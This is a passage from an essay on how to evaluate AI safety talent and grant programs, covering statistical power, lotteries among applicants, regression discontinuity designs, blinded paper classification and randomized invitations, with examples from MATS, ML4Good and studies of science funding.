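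The effect of a workshop can look too small or too large depending on when it is measured. Of ten people who will eventually change topic because of a workshop, perhaps only four have done so after one year, because the others are finishing theses and spending old grants, so the effect looks like 2 points. A different workshop might only bring forward moves that would have happened two years later, so it would look very effective after one year and useless after five. Ryan Kidd of MATS says the fellowship mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers faster, so the earlier measurement is the relevant one for him. The later one is better for a funder who wants to know whether researchers' priorities changed.

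Thomas-Walters adds that even if a program did bring someone into a safety organization, the field may not have grown, because an equally good candidate might otherwise have taken the job. This affects how much good the placement did, but not whether the researcher came to care about extinction.

### How many people a study needs

The obvious remedy is a comparison group whose members resemble the participants in everything except having attended. Even then, chance can swamp the effect. If p₁ is the share who would move without the program and p₂ the share who move with it, each group needs roughly

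n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)² people.

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a program with no effect would appear to have one in about 5% of studies. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance that a study detects a real effect of the assumed size, at 80%. For a rise from 10% to 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196, or about 200 people in each group.

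| Share without the program | Share with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 60 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 25% | 30% | 1,250 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,800 |

Detecting the imaginary workshop's rise from 25% to 30% would take more than 1,200 participants, plus a comparison group of the same size. The workshop had 200, and most real programs are smaller than that. ARENA took 29 people in its early 2026 round, and MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026. Pivotal, another research fellowship, counts 129 alumni across seven cohorts. SPAR, a part-time remote program, is an exception, with about 300 people in one batch, according to a comment in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

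With 30 people in each group, a study would have about a one in five chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share who come to prioritize catastrophic AI risk. If three people shifted in one group and six in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from an 8-point fall to a 28-point rise. That result would not show that the program had failed, because the interval includes both no effect and a large one.

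Programs could get around this by pooling their data. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from AI safety research programs in 2026. If a comparison group of similar people were available, that many fellows would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 15%. But the result would average very different programs, so a funder would not learn which of them worked.

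### Drawing lots among similar applicants

A lottery gives the cleanest comparison. The program scores applications as usual, admits the few outstanding applicants and rejects the clearly weak ones. It then draws lots for the remaining places among those it can't confidently rank, tells them it is doing so, and follows the losers as carefully as the winners. Because only luck separates the two groups, they should start out equally curious about AI risk, and the background trend should affect them equally.

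Science funders already do something close to this, mostly for fairness and to reduce workload. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) describes small grants awarded by lottery among applicants who pass a quality threshold, which about 60% do. In 2025–26, the Academy made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications. If 60% passed again, nearly 500 qualified applicants lost the lottery and could be compared with the winners, so one round would be large enough for the calculation above. The Academy extended the trial to 2028 partly because its grants last up to two years, and three years had been too short to see what research they produced.

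*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that a lottery among all applicants above a threshold may fund a weaker proposal and reject one that is clearly better. Limiting the lottery to applicants of similar quality reduces this problem but leaves a smaller sample to study.

The most encouraging precedent is a two-day mentoring workshop for women who were assistant professors of economics. Too many people applied, so the organizers grouped eligible applicants by research area and chose participants at random. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) pooled six cohorts from between 2004 and 2014 and compared the careers, as of 2018, of 202 women chosen for the workshop and 163 not chosen. The workshop raised the chance of holding a tenured or tenure-track job by 11 percentage points, and the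 chance of tenure at one of the world's top 50 economics departments by 9.3 points. Only seven people could not be found, even after as much as fourteen years.

So a brief program can change careers, and an evaluator who waits long enough can detect the change. But the 11-point effect was only just statistically significant with 365 people. The workshop was also meant to keep women in a profession they had already entered, whereas robustness researchers would have to change direction.

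Applicants who lost the workshop's draw could also apply again, and 28 of the 163 later got in. Ginther and colleagues handled this by comparing people according to the original draw rather than actual attendance, which makes the estimates less precise. If the same proportion of losing applicants later got into an AI safety program, a true rise from 10% to 20% would appear as a rise from about 12% to 20%, and each group would need about 300 people instead of 200. The real proportion could well be higher because there are so many similar fellowships.

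Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work that benefits animals, ran randomized trials of services much like those AI safety groups offer. It offered career calls to 68 of 134 applicants and an online course to 161 of 321, and surveyed everyone six months after they applied. Its staff saw promising differences in what people planned and did, but not in their attitudes, the measure closest to a priority shift because it included views on which causes mattered most.

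Even the promising differences were weakly supported. More people dropped out of the surveys in the control groups than in the groups offered help, so the respondents no longer formed two random samples. When Rethink Priorities reanalyzed the data, the effects were of similar size but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also checked participants' LinkedIn profiles, which avoids both dropout and respondents' wish to please. One commenter recommended continuing the LinkedIn checks and having the profiles rated by someone who didn't know each person's group.

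### Applicants on either side of the line

A program that refuses to draw lots can still use the applicants it narrowly turned down. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and it can be done with old records:

1. Fix the outcome in advance, such as full-time work on catastrophic risk eighteen months after the decision.
2. Order past applicants by score and mark the score at which admission began.
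3. Look up the outcome for people on both sides, including those who never replied to an e-mail.
4. Estimate how the outcome rises with the score on each side, and measure the jump at the line.

An applicant who missed the cutoff by half a point is nearly the same as one who got in by half a point, so if the program had no effect, there should be no jump at the cutoff. Thomas-Walters gives some evidence that small score differences near the cutoff mean little. When a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior safety researchers, their ratings typically changed by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and one of the two strongest performers had at first seemed below average.

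In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt found that applicants just above the funding cutoff in a Dutch program for recent PhDs received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as those just below it, a gap of €180,000. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Inequality in science funding* (2018), the narrow winners were also 50% more likely to be professors by early 2018. A well-known AI safety fellowship might similarly help its alumni get more safety jobs than the applicants it narrowly rejected, even if both groups worried equally about extinction.

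Rejection may also change how applicants behave, which would complicate this design. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared narrow winners and losers of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Narrow losers received $270,000 less from the agency over the first five years, on average, yet a near miss increased the probability of publishing a hit paper within ten years by 6.1%, a result that is only just significant. An applicant rejected by a safety program might also try harder or give up, and in either case her later career would not show what would have happened if the program had never existed.

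The cutoff for admission can be hard to find. In the MATS selection for summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and roughly 600 reached the last stage, where each research group ranked its own applicants. Comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff for that stage would be simple, but at most one in five of those who reached it got an offer, and probably far fewer of those near the cutoff. Comparing them at the admission cutoff instead would require combining many short lists with different standards.

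Other critics think the design compares the wrong people. Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, said that it holds a course for 15 people mostly for the sake of the best three, who may matter more than the other twelve combined. Comparing applicants ranked around fifteenth would not measure the course's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the best three are also the most likely to succeed without the course. Nobody has the data to settle this. The design has another limitation for studying recruitment through safety-adjacent topics. Everyone it compares chose to apply, so few of them are likely to be the unconvinced researchers whom field-builders hoped to reach.

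### Papers before and after a grant

For established researchers, the simplest record is what they publish. As suggested above for the robustness grantees, raters could classify papers without knowing who got a grant. Blinding matters because a rater who knows that a safety funder paid for a paper will tend to classify it as safety work. This study would compare funded applicants with rejected ones, using papers from several years before and after the decision. The estimated effect of the grant is the change among funded applicants minus the change among rejected applicants. If work on catastrophic risk rises from 10% to 30% of papers in the funded group and from 10% to 25% in the rejected group, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points.

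No AI safety funder appears to have published such a comparison, but economists have made similar ones in other fields, usually with software that measures how closely papers match a funder's topic. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, studied NIH competitions that set aside $2–3 million for narrow topics such as pediatric brain tumors. Unrelated budget limits gave some equally good proposals different chances of winning, which made his comparison close to a lottery. The winners' papers moved toward the requested topic, but the effect had faded after four to five years.

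Myers also estimated that it would take roughly $4 million to get a scientist to change direction by 30%, a common amount of change in his data. Biomedical laboratories are expensive, so the figure doesn't carry over to machine learning, but it makes Open Philanthropy's robustness grants, most of them well under $1 million, look like a weak inducement. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) explains that a topic's similarity to scientists' own work mattered far more than money in whether they applied at all. This favors inviting researchers through topics near their own, but it also suggests that most who accept won't move far, because they won't have to.

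In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) found that applicants to targeted calls moved toward the topic more than non-applicants did, but that funded and rejected applicants moved at a similar rate. Perhaps people apply when they are already heading that way, in which case the grant has little effect on their direction. Or writing the proposal may change what researchers think about, so that the call also affects those who are rejected. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have separated the two explanations. If the second is right, comparing funded and rejected applicants would miss some of the funder's effect, and an AI safety funder would need a third group of similar researchers who never applied.

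Two other studies suggest refinements. Madsen and Nielsen, in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, compared matched groups of British grant recipients, 10,475 researchers in all, who had received either grants with set themes or grants for topics they chose themselves. Because both groups had funding, the comparison can isolate the effect of the theme. The Research on Research Institute's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* tracked everything that grantees in Norway and Switzerland published, including papers not linked to the grant. An evaluation of AI safety grants should do the same, because a professor can assign one student to the funder's problem without changing what the rest of the group works on.

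All of these methods measure topic shift and can't show whether anyone's priorities changed.

### Randomizing the invitation

None of the designs so far compares the safety-adjacent framing with the candid one. An organizer could do so by taking a list of authors from a machine-learning conference and randomly assigning each person to receive one of two truthful invitations to the same workshop. One would describe the technical problems, and the other would also say that catastrophic risk is the reason for the event. Two or three years later, people who don't know who received which invitation would record what everyone on the list now works on and, where they can, what each person has turned down.

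The evaluator must track everyone invited, including those who deleted the e-mail. Comparing only those who attended would reintroduce selection bias, because a candid invitation will tend to attract people who are already worried, while a bland one will attract a wider mix.

Detecting a shift in priorities takes a very large sample because few people make the shift. In the earlier example, the adjacent invitation brings in 100 people, two of whom come to prioritize catastrophic risk, and the candid one brings in 20, four of whom do. If each result took 1,000 invitations, a study could detect the difference in attendance with about 135 invitations of each kind. Detecting the difference in priorities, 0.2% against 0.4%, would take about 11,700 of each kind, more in total than the 19,874 invitations AI Impacts sent for its 2024 survey. An organizer with an ordinary budget would therefore see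 quickly that the adjacent invitation draws more people, but might never learn that the candid one led twice as many to prioritize catastrophic risk.

Colleagues also talk to each other, so if two students in one laboratory get different invitations, both will soon learn the real reason for the workshop. Sending the same version to everyone in a laboratory would avoid this but require even more participants. Field's randomized passages are still the closest thing to such a trial.

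### What holds evaluators back

Thomas-Walters, a specialist in program evaluation who is new to AI safety, audited 17 AI safety talent programs. None had published results for a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomized study, and none had chosen its measures of success before running a cohort. Only two reported the response rate for the survey behind their claims. She estimates that at least $70 million has gone into such programs. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* had already asked for collaborators to study what fellows would have done without the programs, but as far as she could find, nobody had done so.

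Her explanation is mostly sympathetic. The programs are small and busy, and the people who run them generally have no training in evaluation. Kidd gave more specific reasons why MATS would not randomize. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and the best mentors might leave if MATS assigned them fellows at random. The most important results, such as new research organizations, appear six to eighteen months after the fellowship. He also expects human-level AI within a few years, so he is reluctant to use a cohort for an experiment.

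These are serious objections to a lottery but weak objections to looking up past applicants. As Thomas-Walters answered, looking them up would not force a fellow on any mentor or make any cohort worse. It would raise a question of consent, since applicants gave their details to get a place, not to become research subjects. She suggests either asking past applicants for permission or showing that the program has a legitimate interest in using their data, and adding a consent checkbox to future forms.

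Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS without publishing them. He thought that grantmakers who know the research well might judge a program better than an outside evaluator, partly because nobody can directly observe a reduction in existential risk. He has a point about the quality of research, but an evaluator needs no special insight into alignment to find out whether the people a program rejected ended up doing the same work as the people it accepted.

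ML4Good published its own impact assessment after reading the audit. The assessment includes a response rate and an estimate for alumni who didn't answer, but no comparison group. ML4Good says it will aim to include one for its next cohort.
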